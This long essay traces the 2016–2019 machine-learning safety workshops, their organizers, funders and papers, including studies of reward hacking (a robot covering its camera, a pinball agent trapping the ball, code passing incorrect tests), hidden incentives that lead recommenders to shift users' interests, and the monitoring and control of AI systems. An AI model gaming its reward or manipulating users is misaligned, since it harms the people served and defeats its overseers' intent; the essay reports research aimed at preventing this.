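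Ordinary corruption includes noise, blur and fog. Gilmer and colleagues had argued the year before that researchers should measure and reduce errors under random noise, partly because such errors and adversarial examples are related. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose a camera adds independent, normally distributed noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each of the 150,000 values in a photograph, and the classifier gets one noisy copy in 1,000 wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, it must be about $3.1\sigma$ from the original photograph, because noise moves the image further than that in any one direction only once in 1,000 times. The total length of the noise is about $\sqrt{150{,}000}\,\sigma \approx 387\sigma$, so an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change only about 1/125 as large as the noise.

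Doubling the distance to the boundary would require reducing the error rate under noise from one in 1,000 to about three in 10 billion. Real boundaries are curved, so these figures are only approximate. However, some of the same researchers had proved a similar relationship for an artificial dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors even when the classifier's ordinary error rate was below one in 100 million. Making a classifier robust to noise and to small deliberate changes may therefore be partly the same problem.

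These rosters overlap heavily with those of the safety series. Steinhardt helped organize all three security workshops, the three Reliable Machine Learning workshops and Aligned Artificial Intelligence. Liang helped organize the New York safety workshop and the security workshops of 2017 and 2019. Dietterich had been an organizer in New York and now ran the workshop on uncertainty. Adrian Weller also ran a workshop at ICML on 14 June 2019, on learning with a human in the loop. Four of the six organizers of the first Reliable Machine Learning workshop were running workshops in the same building that day, in three different rooms, and none of the three workshops had "safety" in its title. The other two organizers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, had come from MIRI.

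### Vancouver, December 2019

The last of the five workshops, *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making*, had "safety" in its title, but none of its organizers had organized a workshop in the safety series. NeurIPS (2019) names them as Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, Shie Mannor, Yisong Yue, Marek Petrik and Yinlam Chow. They wanted systems that interact safely with their users and perform well despite noise, changes in the environment and misspecified models. NeurIPS (2019) lists power systems, health care, finance, robotics and self-driving cars among the applications.

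Most of the talks treated safety as a matter of guarantees under uncertainty. A speaker from EPFL in Switzerland discussed distributionally robust optimization, which chooses the decision with the best expected result under the worst probability distribution that is reasonably close to the data. Suppose a power company has seen storms on 10% of days. One plan costs 1 on a calm day and 20 on a stormy one, and a safer plan always costs 4. At the observed rate, the first plan is better, with an average cost of 2.9. But if the company can't rule out a true rate of 20%, the first plan could cost 4.8 on average, so the robust choice is the safer plan. The abstract reported a proof that a version of this method is the least conservative possible for a given limit on the risk of underestimating the true cost.

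A speaker from Cornell discussed how to evaluate a new policy using records of an old one, which matters in medicine because doctors can't try a policy on patients just to see what happens. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of decisions. If two policies agree 90% of the time at each step, they agree on all 50 steps of a sequence only about 0.5% of the time, so only about 50 of 10,000 records would match the new policy throughout. The speaker presented an estimator that makes the best possible use of such data, but acknowledged that some problems remain intractable.

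The talk closest to value alignment came from the University of Texas at Austin and was about safe imitation learning, where a robot learns from a demonstrator whose reward function it does not know. The speaker noted in the abstract that very little work had been done on this problem. Some people from the safety side did attend, however. The roughly 80 named poster presenters included Krakovna; Matteo Turchetta, whose work on safe exploration she had highlighted in 2016; and Shun Zhang, who had worked with Satinder Singh on how a robot should ask about side effects.

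## New Orleans, May 2019: the Safe Machine Learning workshop

Safe Machine Learning, a workshop for safety researchers, met on Monday 6 May 2019 in room R6 of the Ernest N. Morial Convention Centre in New Orleans. Victoria Krakovna helped to run it. About 100 people came, although the schedule from ICLR (2019) shows that year's workshops running at the same time as the main conference.

Four of the eight organizers worked at DeepMind, Alphabet's London AI laboratory: Krakovna, Silvia Chiappa, Ray Jiang and Jonathan Uesato. The other four, according to ICLR, were Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Adrian Weller of Cambridge, Andrew Trask of Oxford and Christina Heinze-Deml of ETH Zürich. Weller and Jacob Steinhardt were the two people who had organized every Reliable Machine Learning workshop. Steinhardt was not an organizer of this one, but he helped organize another ICLR workshop, *Debugging Machine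 Learning Models* (2019), on finding and correcting a model's systematic mistakes before it is deployed.

The Sydney call had not used the word "safety", but this workshop had "safe" in its title. In the abstract, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the organizers wrote that they expected the workshop to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety and explore where their approaches overlapped. They also hoped to persuade people at ICLR that the good effects of their work do "not come for free".

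### Specification, robustness and assurance

The organizers sorted safety problems into three areas, a division they credited to a 2018 article by Ortega and colleagues. Specification means defining the purpose of a system. Robustness means designing the system to withstand perturbations. Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does, before and during its operation. A cleaning robot that covers its own camera to stop seeing dirt has a specification problem. If it cleans tiles well but soaks the first carpet it meets, it has a robustness problem. If its owner can't tell what it is doing, or can't stop it, it has an assurance problem.

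| Area | Topics in the call for papers |
|---|---|
| Specification | Reward hacking, side effects, fairness |
| Robustness | Adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness, safe exploration |
| Assurance | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

Each area mixes concerns from the two camps. Specification, for example, covers both fairness in hiring and lending and reward hacking, problems that can both arise from a substitute objective. A model that learns to predict a company's past hiring decisions will reproduce any prejudice in them, because predicting those decisions was only a substitute for finding good candidates. The boat-racing agent's substitute objective was the game's score. The abstract of *Safe Machine Learning*, an ICML tutorial later that year, used the same three areas and described specification as dealing with objectives that are "only surrogates of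 desired ones".

Some of the call's wording predated the division. The questions about adaptation and monitoring reused phrases from the Reliable Machine Learning calls, including one about an agent in "radically new contexts". The call did not list value learning or preference learning as a topic, although the organizers named value alignment as one of the fields they hoped to attract. Krakovna did list "preference learning" under specification in her Future of Life Institute report on the workshop.

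The areas are somewhat loosely defined. Errors in a learned reward function, for example, belong under both specification and robustness. Privacy also seems an odd fit for assurance, since a model can leak its training data even when its operators monitor and control it well. This looseness did little harm, though, because the organizers wanted people to notice overlaps.

### The 35 papers

Krakovna gave an exact breakdown of the accepted papers, with one label for each.

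| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety or value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

One paper in seven was therefore on the long-term side. Krakovna attributed the large share of papers on adversarial examples to the submissions, since half of the near-term submissions were on that subject. Selection barely changed this share, as 14 of the 30 accepted near-term papers (47%) were on adversarial examples. She did not report how many submissions were on value alignment, so we cannot tell whether the reviewers favoured them. The reviewers named by ICLR (2019) came from both the near-term and long-term camps.

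Giving each paper one label also hides some of the mixing. The organizers' list of *accepted papers* includes one on adversarial training by Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on off switches and reward design. Two of the five value alignment papers, the ones on traps and on unseen environments, could easily have been labeled safe reinforcement learning.

After publishing the first version of the call, the organizers had also raised the page limit from four to eight, hidden authors' names from the reviewers and moved the deadline to 1 March, which left three weeks for reviewing instead of four.

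### Hidden incentives for distributional shift

*Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, is about systems that cause distributional shift themselves because it makes their task easier. Most research on distributional shift treats the change as something that happens to a system. Krakovna's example is a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. Predictions are easier in the early morning, so the robot wakes the owner up early. Jan Leike, a co-author, had studied a similar incentive in the Barcelona paper on agents that influence the evidence about their own goals.

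A designer can try to prevent this by making the system myopic, so that it optimizes only its immediate reward and has no reason to work toward an easier future. Changing the world would still improve the system's results, so the incentive remains, but the system does not act on it. Krueger and his co-authors called such an incentive hidden. Their main claim was that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal it.

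The change they studied was meta-learning, in which an outer learning process adjusts an inner one. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a revised version of the paper, describes two tests. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so its reward in each round depends on both its current and previous moves.

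| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting raises its reward by 1/2 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per round and one that always cooperates gets 0, so cooperating is better in the long run. But a myopic agent should defect. An agent passes the test by defecting, which shows that it isn't giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

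Ordinary training almost always produced agents that passed. With population-based training, agents often failed, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short. Each agent's own training was as myopic as before and still encouraged defection, but the selection between agents favoured cooperation. An agent that has been cooperating starts the next round in a better position, so it tends to score higher when the outer process compares results and copies the better agents.

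Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without meta-learning, using Q-learning, the method behind the DQNs in the intrinsic fear paper. They set the agent to ignore all future reward, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Such an agent mostly repeats its last move, so most of its experience of defecting comes straight after defecting, when it earns −1/2, and most of its experience of cooperating comes straight after cooperating, when it earns 0. This makes the comparison between the two moves unfair, and cooperating can look about as good as defecting.

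In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, that prediction is worse, but the other number stops varying in the next round and becomes trivially easy to predict. Ordinary learners passed this test too, and meta-learning again led to failures.

As a remedy, the researchers proposed context swapping, in which several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner comes next, so cooperating no longer improves its standing against the others. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. One exception was a population of ten with the shortest interval, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

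The 2020 version also includes a simulated news recommender, where the remedy did not work well. In the simulation, showing users an article makes them more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning users' interests, or by changing those interests and which users visit most. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Compared with other recommenders of the same accuracy, those trained this way caused more drift above 60% accuracy and less below it.

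Krueger and colleagues noted that they had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how strongly real news feeds change people. It does show that a developer who switches training methods to gain accuracy, without changing the objective, could end up with a recommender that changes its users more. I.i.d. test data would not reveal this, because fixed examples can't shift in response to the predictions.

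### Quantilization

In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), Ryan Carey tested a remedy for reward hacking, which he called specification gaming. Jessica Taylor, an organizer of the 2016 New York workshop, had proposed that an agent should pick a good action at random from among fairly normal ones, instead of looking for the action with the highest score.

"Fairly normal" is defined relative to a base distribution, such as what people do when they attempt the task. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under that distribution, and let $U(a)$ be the designer's score for it. For $q$ between 0 and 1, a $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions by $U$, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together have probability $q$ under $D$, and chooses among those in proportion to $D$. For instance, a 0.1-quantilizer based on human behaviour picks at random from the highest-scoring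 tenth of what people do. With $q = 1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximizer limited to things people might do.

Because the kept actions have total probability $q$, the quantilizer has to scale them up by $1/q$ to make a total of 1. So its probability of choosing any action is at most

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be some harm that the score leaves out. The harm can be anything, as long as it is never negative. Then

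$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the base distribution. This bound is appealing because it holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. If people attempting the task rarely cause a disaster, a quantilizer that copies the better attempts can't cause one very often either.

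The delivery assistant from the discussion of Goodfellow's 2017 talk illustrates the bound. One plan in 10,000 gets the highest score but is really worth −100. If the base distribution is a random choice of plan, the expected harm from bad plans is 100/10,000, or 0.01.

| $q$ | Chance of choosing a bad plan | Limit on expected harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 5.0 |
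| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 | 8.9 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 10 | −1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 100 | −100 |

The actual harm equals the limit in every row, because the bad plans always rank first and so are always among those the quantilizer chooses from. A mild quantilizer does almost as well as possible. But the best choice of $q$ depends on how rare and how harmful the bad plans are, and a designer who knew that could probably have fixed the reward model. In the earlier example, the assistant that picked the best of 100 random plans averaged 8.8, much like the 0.01-quantilizer here, so limited search already gives some of the same protection.

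MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Taylor's proposal and listed its weak points. The proposal depends entirely on the base distribution, and quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions in a row at $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of ten actions can be up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the bound is useless for any harm that depends on the whole sequence.

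Carey added a theoretical result about what the hidden part of the reward may look like. He wrote the true value of an action as $U(a) + I(a)$, where $I$ is whatever the designer left out, and assumed that the demonstrations lose no more than $k$ on average through $I$. If $I$ is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q},$$

and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If $I$ can be arbitrarily large in both directions, the quantilizer has no guarantee at all, and only plain imitation does. To see why, suppose that half of the demonstrations gain 1,000 points that the score misses and the other half lose 1,000. The average hidden loss is zero. But if the score happens to favour the second half, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 1,000 every time.

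He then tried the method on three simple tasks, each with a written-down reward that differed from the true one. His quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the human attempts with the highest written-down reward. For the car task, he played all 901 attempts himself.

| Task | Reward given to the agent | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
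| Get a car out of a valley to a finish line | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Make a simulated leg hop forward | Forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at $q = 0.01$, otherwise similar |
| Play video pinball without a known trick | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks but beat imitation on only one. That one was not pinball, where the theory predicted the best result because only there was the hidden part of the reward never positive. Carey wrote in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, and the Future of Life Institute wrote in its summary that it beat both imitation and reinforcement learning in every environment. His results section supports neither claim. A fair reading is that quantilization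 was much safer than maximizing a bad reward, but that imitating people was usually safer still and required no reward function.

Few people have built on the method since. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Research on specification gaming has shifted to language models. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses cases such as models learning to write code that passes incorrect tests.

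### Avoiding known dangers in new places

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent that has learned about a danger in training will avoid the same danger in a new environment. Their agents could fail as often as necessary while training in a simulator, but had only one attempt in a new environment and could not learn any further there.

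The environments were five-by-five grids, each with one lava square and one goal. Reaching the goal earned +1 and stepping on the lava earned −1, and either ended the attempt. An attempt also ended after 50 steps, with no reward. Kenton and colleagues regarded running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching lava as a catastrophe. The agent saw the whole grid in the easier version, but in the harder one it saw only the squares around it and had to move to uncover the rest.

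A standard DQN still walked into lava on new grids after training on 1,000 others, even though agents could do perfectly on their training grids. One remedy was to train nine networks from different random starting points and average their estimates. If each network would step into lava in 10% of new situations, and their mistakes were independent, a majority of the nine would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. In practice, the networks learn from the same grids and make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller.

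Another remedy was a blocker, a separate classifier that learns from the training data which moves lead straight into lava. If the blocker classifies the agent's chosen move as dangerous, the agent has to try its next choice, and if the blocker rejects every move, the attempt ends. The danger model in the intrinsic fear paper from Barcelona altered the reward during training, whereas the blocker vetoes moves after training.

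Both remedies reduced catastrophes significantly, even with few training grids. With more than 100 training grids, agents that used the blocker touched lava less often than the plain DQN but also reached the goal less often, perhaps because the blocker prevented too many safe moves.

The July 2019 version of the paper includes a harder test that Krakovna's summary does not mention, using CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps from left to right to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues simplified the game so that lava was the only hazard. Combining five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, and the researchers suspected that timing was the reason. On the grids, the fatal move comes one step before the lava, but in CoinRun an agent may jump and spend several steps in the air, unable to change course, before landing in lava. The paper has no blocker results for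 CoinRun, but the blocker used on the grids would have had the same difficulty, because it learns to recognize only the last step before a catastrophe.

The five agents were still useful for predicting catastrophes. After training, each agent estimates how well its attempt is going, and disagreement between the estimates is a sign of uncertainty. With ten training levels, using the disagreement as well as the average estimate made it easier to predict a catastrophe one step ahead, so the agent could call for human help. But it helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, which would give a person time to intervene.

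Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) studied a related problem in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. Their agent also practised in varied, harmless environments, but it kept learning in the dangerous one and planned its exploration to avoid actions that might end in catastrophe. They reported higher rewards and fewer failures than strong existing methods in simulated driving and three other tasks.

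### Traps and regulators

Vanessa Kosoy's "Delegative Reinforcement Learning" was the most theoretical of the five. Learning by trial and error is risky when some errors are permanent, and an agent that has never tried an action can't be sure it won't cause permanent harm. Kosoy's algorithm therefore delegates some decisions to an external advisor.

Kosoy measured success by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. In a trap, regret grows in proportion to time, so an agent that loses 1 a day has lost 1,000 after 1,000 days. She showed that her algorithm avoids traps and keeps regret sublinear, so the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. If regret grew with the square root of time, for example, the total after 1,000 days would be about 32. But the advisor has to know enough to stay out of traps, and there may be no such advisor for a task that no human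 understands well.

In "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety", Jack Clark of OpenAI and Gillian Hadfield, who had spoken about contracts in Long Beach, proposed that governments require AI developers to buy regulatory services from private companies. Governments would oversee these regulators instead of writing detailed rules themselves. Krakovna summarized the expected benefits as regulation that works across borders and keeps up with the technology. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on governments being able to tell good regulators from permissive ones.

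### The talks

Each of the three areas had one invited and one contributed talk. David Krueger gave the contributed talk on specification, and Hadfield-Menell gave the invited one, on formalizing value alignment within inverse reinforcement learning.

For robustness, the organizers invited Ian Goodfellow, whose talk was listed in the ICLR programme as "The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples". A dynamic defence changes over time, so an input that fools it once may not fool it again. The usual measure of accuracy does not capture this advantage. Suppose a fixed classifier gets 99% of images right. An attacker who submits random images needs about 100 attempts to find a mistake, and can then reuse that image and succeed every time. If the classifier made mistakes on different images each time, the same image would work only once in 100 attempts, although the measured accuracy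 would still be 99%. Goodfellow had raised the danger of repeatable errors the year before, when he expressed reservations about the test set attack. In New Orleans he also encouraged researchers to look beyond small perturbations within a norm limit.

Avraham Ruderman spoke about looking for an agent's worst performance instead of measuring its average. He and his co-authors, including Uesato, found surprising failures this way, such as agents that could handle complicated mazes but could not find the goal in simple ones. People would have little reason to test such agents on simple mazes.

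Cynthia Rudin gave the invited talk on assurance. She argued that a model need not lose accuracy to be interpretable, particularly in practical applications, although many researchers assume that it must. She also argued that interpretability helps with research problems in every area of safety. In the contributed talk, Beomsu Kim discussed pictures that explain a classifier's decision by showing how much each pixel affects it. These pictures are clearer for networks trained on adversarial examples, and Kim offered an explanation of why.

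### The panels

Rudin and Hadfield-Menell joined Catherine Olsson and Himabindu Lakkaraju just before lunch for a panel on overlaps between safety research areas. According to the Future of Life Institute, the main conclusion was that progress in interpretability would help with all safety problems. Rudin had argued the same thing that morning, so the panel's conclusion adds little independent support. The other overlap, which Goodfellow had described in 2017, was between adversarial examples and agents that exploit their reward functions.

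There was also a warning that, although near-term and long-term problems are often similar, a method that fixes a near-term problem might not be general enough to help with value alignment.

The value alignment papers provide some evidence for this. Combining several agents and context swapping both worked in tiny environments but stopped working in somewhat harder ones, although the problem looked the same. The gap between a 2019 system and a far more capable future one is much larger. But the diagnosis did transfer in both cases. Training methods that failed Krueger's small tests also caused more drift in the simulation, so near-term experiments may be a better guide to what will go wrong than to how to fix it.

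Goodfellow, Jiang and Rohin Shah discussed research priorities in the last session, which Krakovna moderated. They recommended research on adversarial examples with realistic threat models, more input from social scientists on definitions of fairness, and better cybersecurity. They also wanted more complex environments for testing value alignment. One suggestion was Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, where an agent could be asked to build new structures without touching the existing ones.

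## Organizers, sponsors and the balance of topics compared

Only one of the eight New Orleans organizers, Adrian Weller, had helped run any of the four earlier workshops. Eighteen people organized the five workshops, and 13 of them organized only one.

| Organizer | Affiliation at the time | New York, June 2016 | Barcelona, Dec. 2016 | Sydney, Aug. 2017 | Long Beach, Dec. 2017 | New Orleans, May 2019 |
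|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Adrian Weller | Cambridge; also the Alan Turing Institute by 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Berkeley | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | Yes | Yes | | | |
| David Duvenaud | Toronto | | Yes | | Yes | |
| Tom Dietterich | Oregon State | Yes | | | | |
| Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor | MIRI | Yes | | | | |
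| Smitha Milli | Berkeley | | | Yes | | |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | | | | Yes | |
| David Krueger | Not listed | | | | Yes | |
| Silvia Chiappa, Ray Jiang, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato | DeepMind | | | | | Yes |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Cambridge | | | | | Yes |
| Andrew Trask | Oxford | | | | | Yes |
| Christina Heinze-Deml | ETH Zürich | | | | | Yes |

Critch and Taylor, the two organizers from MIRI, helped organize only the New York workshop. The later workshops still gave more attention to human values, probably largely because of the Berkeley researchers. Hadfield-Menell joined the organizers for Barcelona, where Steinhardt's call had a separate heading for value learning for the first time. Milli presented a poster on off switches there and helped organize the Sydney workshop eight months later. Dragan gave an invited talk in Barcelona and was an organizer in Long Beach the following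 year.

Besides the organizers, 44 people reviewed papers for New Orleans. They included Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and Sven Gowal, who worked on adversarial examples; Solon Barocas, Niki Kilbertus and Muhammad Bilal Zafar, who worked on fairness; and Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and Tom Everitt, who worked on alignment. Steinhardt and Milli also reviewed. People from all three fields were evidently willing to judge papers under a common description of safety. But reviewers usually read papers separately and may never meet, so the list is only weak evidence that they worked together.

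### Who paid for the workshops

According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the institute "co-organized and sponsored" the New York workshop. Steinhardt's call lists no sponsors, and none of the workshop's six organizers gave the institute as an affiliation, so the institute probably contributed mostly money.

That money came from a programme that awarded $7.1 million to 37 research teams, with Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy as its main donors. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) lists the New York workshop under Liang's $255,160 grant for work on robustness and detecting failures. Neither the institute nor Kumar states how much of the grant went to the workshop.

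All six New York organizers had a connection to the programme. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016), Dietterich had $200,000 for research on detecting and explaining anomalies. Weller had $50,000 to study AI agents that would police other AI agents, a project described in the Future of Life Institute's *Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents*. The institute also listed a paper by Steinhardt under Liang's grant, and papers by Critch and Taylor under a grant to their MIRI colleague Benya Fallenstein. Among those involved in later workshops, Long Beach speakers Christiano and Owain Evans held grants, and Krakovna was a member of the institute.

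For the Barcelona workshop, Steinhardt and his co-organizers thanked Open Philanthropy, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge research centre. No amounts have been found. The sponsors were not fully independent of each other. CSER announced in *1 million grant for research into long term impact* that it would share £1 million from the Future of Life Institute with an Oxford centre, and that Open Philanthropy and Musk had provided the money. However, CSER may have paid for its part of the workshop from other funds. Krakovna thanked the sponsors of the New Orleans workshop without naming them.

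Grants to similar workshops suggest that the sums were small. Open Philanthropy reports contributing $6,771 to the 2017 security workshop in Long Beach, a figure it updated in 2020. Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $2,539 for the same event. Open Philanthropy recommended $3,000 and $3,500 for two later ICLR workshops. Its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* describes a May 2017 grant of $1,337,600, almost 200 times the larger figure for the security workshop. With sums this small, a funder could think a workshop worth supporting even if it expected very little to come of it.

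### What the funders wanted

CSER wanted the workshops to "embed safety in the wider field". It wrote that the Barcelona workshop had encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on safety, but did not name any of them.

Open Philanthropy set out its aims more fully when it explained the Stanford grant. It wanted to train younger researchers, make technical progress and establish AI safety as a field. Liang proposed to work on adversarial attacks, verification, ways to measure a model's uncertainty, and ways to specify goals in ordinary language. He expected this to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to the risks from advanced AI, which might lead more and better researchers to work on those risks. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems were most promising, but preferred to leave his agenda open and keep discussing it. It later recommended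 $1,111,000 over three years for a group led by Steinhardt at Berkeley to work on robustness and value learning.

The same funder saw a danger in this approach. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy reviewed the $1,186,000 it had given to the institute's programme and said it had become more concerned that researchers might describe a project as relevant to safety and then continue the work they would have done anyway. Workshops have the same problem. A paper on adversarial examples may be useful for safety whatever its author's motives, but if the author would have written it regardless, the workshop contributed only a different audience.

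In the same update, Open Philanthropy wrote that the New York workshop appeared to have helped build the field. It gave no evidence for this, and it disclosed that Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, which had also funded the workshop, reviewed the page before publication. Everyone involved had a reason to view the workshop favorably, though the assessment may well be right.

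### How much of the work was about alignment

Kumar's page on Liang has the only account found of what people discussed in New York. Kumar lists four questions:

- how to estimate the effect of an action from experiments or from existing records, such as medical data;
- how to train classifiers that withstand attacks on their training or test data;
- how to train reinforcement learning agents to avoid risk when their model may be wrong and they can't observe everything;
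- how to guarantee that a learned policy obeys rules about the order of events, such as never entering a junction before the light turns green.

Participants also recommended a "red team", a group that tries to corrupt a system's data before a real attacker does. None of the four questions is about learning what people value, although a short summary may have left out less common subjects. Similarly, uncertainty about the goal appeared in only one clause of the New York call.

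The available counts for all five workshops are very uneven.

| Workshop | Robustness and reliability | Objectives and human values | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2016 | All four questions in Kumar's summary | None of the four | All papers |
| Barcelona, 2016 | 6 of 29 papers | 2 of 29 papers | 21 papers |
| Sydney, 2017 | – | – | All papers |
| Long Beach, 2017 | 2 of 3 contributed talks | At most 1 of 3 | Balance of the posters |
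| New Orleans, 2019 | 17 of 35 papers (49%) | 5 of 35 papers (14%) | None |

The Barcelona row assumes that CSER's total of 29 includes the five contributed talks. The titles of 21 papers are unknown, so the share on objectives and values could be anywhere from 7% to 79%. This range is too wide to tell whether alignment's share of the papers rose or fell between 2016 and 2019.

Even the New Orleans figures depend on the definition of robustness. The 17 robustness papers consist of 14 on adversarial examples and three that the Future of Life Institute labeled "other robustness". The organizers also put verification and safe exploration under robustness. Counting the two papers on verification and the three on safe reinforcement learning would raise the total to 22, or 63%.

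In New Orleans, the organizers had more control over the talks than over what people submitted. Two of the six main talks were about objectives, so alignment had a third of the talks but only a seventh of the papers. The Long Beach workshop had a similar gap between its theme and its contributed talks.

### Whether the workshops led to joint work

No participant is known to have credited any of the five workshops with a joint paper, a new co-author or a job. The Future of Life Institute described several overlaps that panellists saw in New Orleans but named no project that came out of them. The most favourable report from a participant is about New York. According to Kumar, Liang, who was an organizer, thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around the four questions in Kumar's summary, which leave out alignment.

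People rarely record where they met a co-author, so the lack of records is only weak evidence that the workshops led to no collaborations. A better test would compare how often robustness and alignment researchers wrote papers together before and after attending, and make the same comparison for similar researchers who did not attend. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

Several apparent connections probably have other explanations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and Dragan wrote about obedience together between the Barcelona and Long Beach workshops, but all three worked at Berkeley, and Hadfield-Menell and Dragan had written together before Barcelona. Ryan Carey's New Orleans paper tested Taylor's idea of quantilization, but the Future of Life Institute lists Taylor's paper under a different workshop, on AI and ethics, at a 2016 conference in Phoenix. Hadfield-Menell's paper with Marc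 Khoury on adversarial training is a better candidate, since an alignment researcher had moved into robustness, but there is no sign that a workshop prompted it.

Steinhardt and Liang did connect robustness to long-term risk in joint work, although Steinhardt was already Liang's doctoral student. Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016) presented *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* at a meeting of the Future of Life Institute's grant holders. (The slides are dated January 2016 but cite work from NIPS 2016, so they are probably from January 2017.) The three warned, as Goodfellow did in Long Beach in December 2017, that an adversary or a maximizing agent could seek out even a model's rare errors.

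One of their proposals was a model that either answers correctly or outputs "don't know". It checks every mapping from inputs to answers that fits the training data perfectly, and answers only if they all agree. If one of those mappings is the true one, every answer the model gives must be right. Suppose that a system for translating questions into database queries is trained on "population Texas", "population Ohio" and "area Texas", and that each word always adds the same symbols to the query. The system can then work out the query for "area Ohio" by adding the queries for "area Texas" and "population Ohio" and subtracting the one for "population Texas". It has to output "don't know" for "area Utah" because "Utah" was not in its training data. Checking every mapping is slow, so Liang and colleagues picked two at random and had the model answer only when those two agreed. They trained it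 on 800 questions about American geography and tested it on another 280.

Their other proposal was a way to estimate a model's error without knowing any of the right answers, which would help with monitoring after a distributional shift. It requires three sources of evidence that make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. For a spam filter, these might be an email's text, its sender and its links. In a simplified version with two possible answers, let $a_i$ be the accuracy of source $i$, assumed to be the same for spam and ordinary mail. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

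$$A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j).$$

If $c_{ij} = 2A_{ij} - 1$, then $c_{ij} = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$, and therefore

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

Suppose the text and the sender agree on 74% of emails, the text and the links on 70%, and the sender and the links on 65%. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. If the text does better than guessing, its accuracy must be 90%, even though nobody has labeled any emails. But if a spammer learns to fake both the sender and the links, those two sources will make the same mistakes, agree more often and look more accurate than they are. Liang and colleagues ended their talk by asking whether they could weaken the assumptions.

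## What followed after 2019

Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, Aligned Artificial Intelligence and Safe Machine Learning do not appear to have met again under those names. The closest match is the ICLR workshop *Robust and reliable machine learning in the real world*, held on 7 May 2021. Its organizers asked whether principled research on robustness could come closer to the changes that systems encounter in practice, much like the question that opened the New York call. None of the nine organizers had organized a workshop in the earlier series. The similar title is weak evidence of a connection, because "in the wild" and "in the real world" are stock phrases in machine learning.

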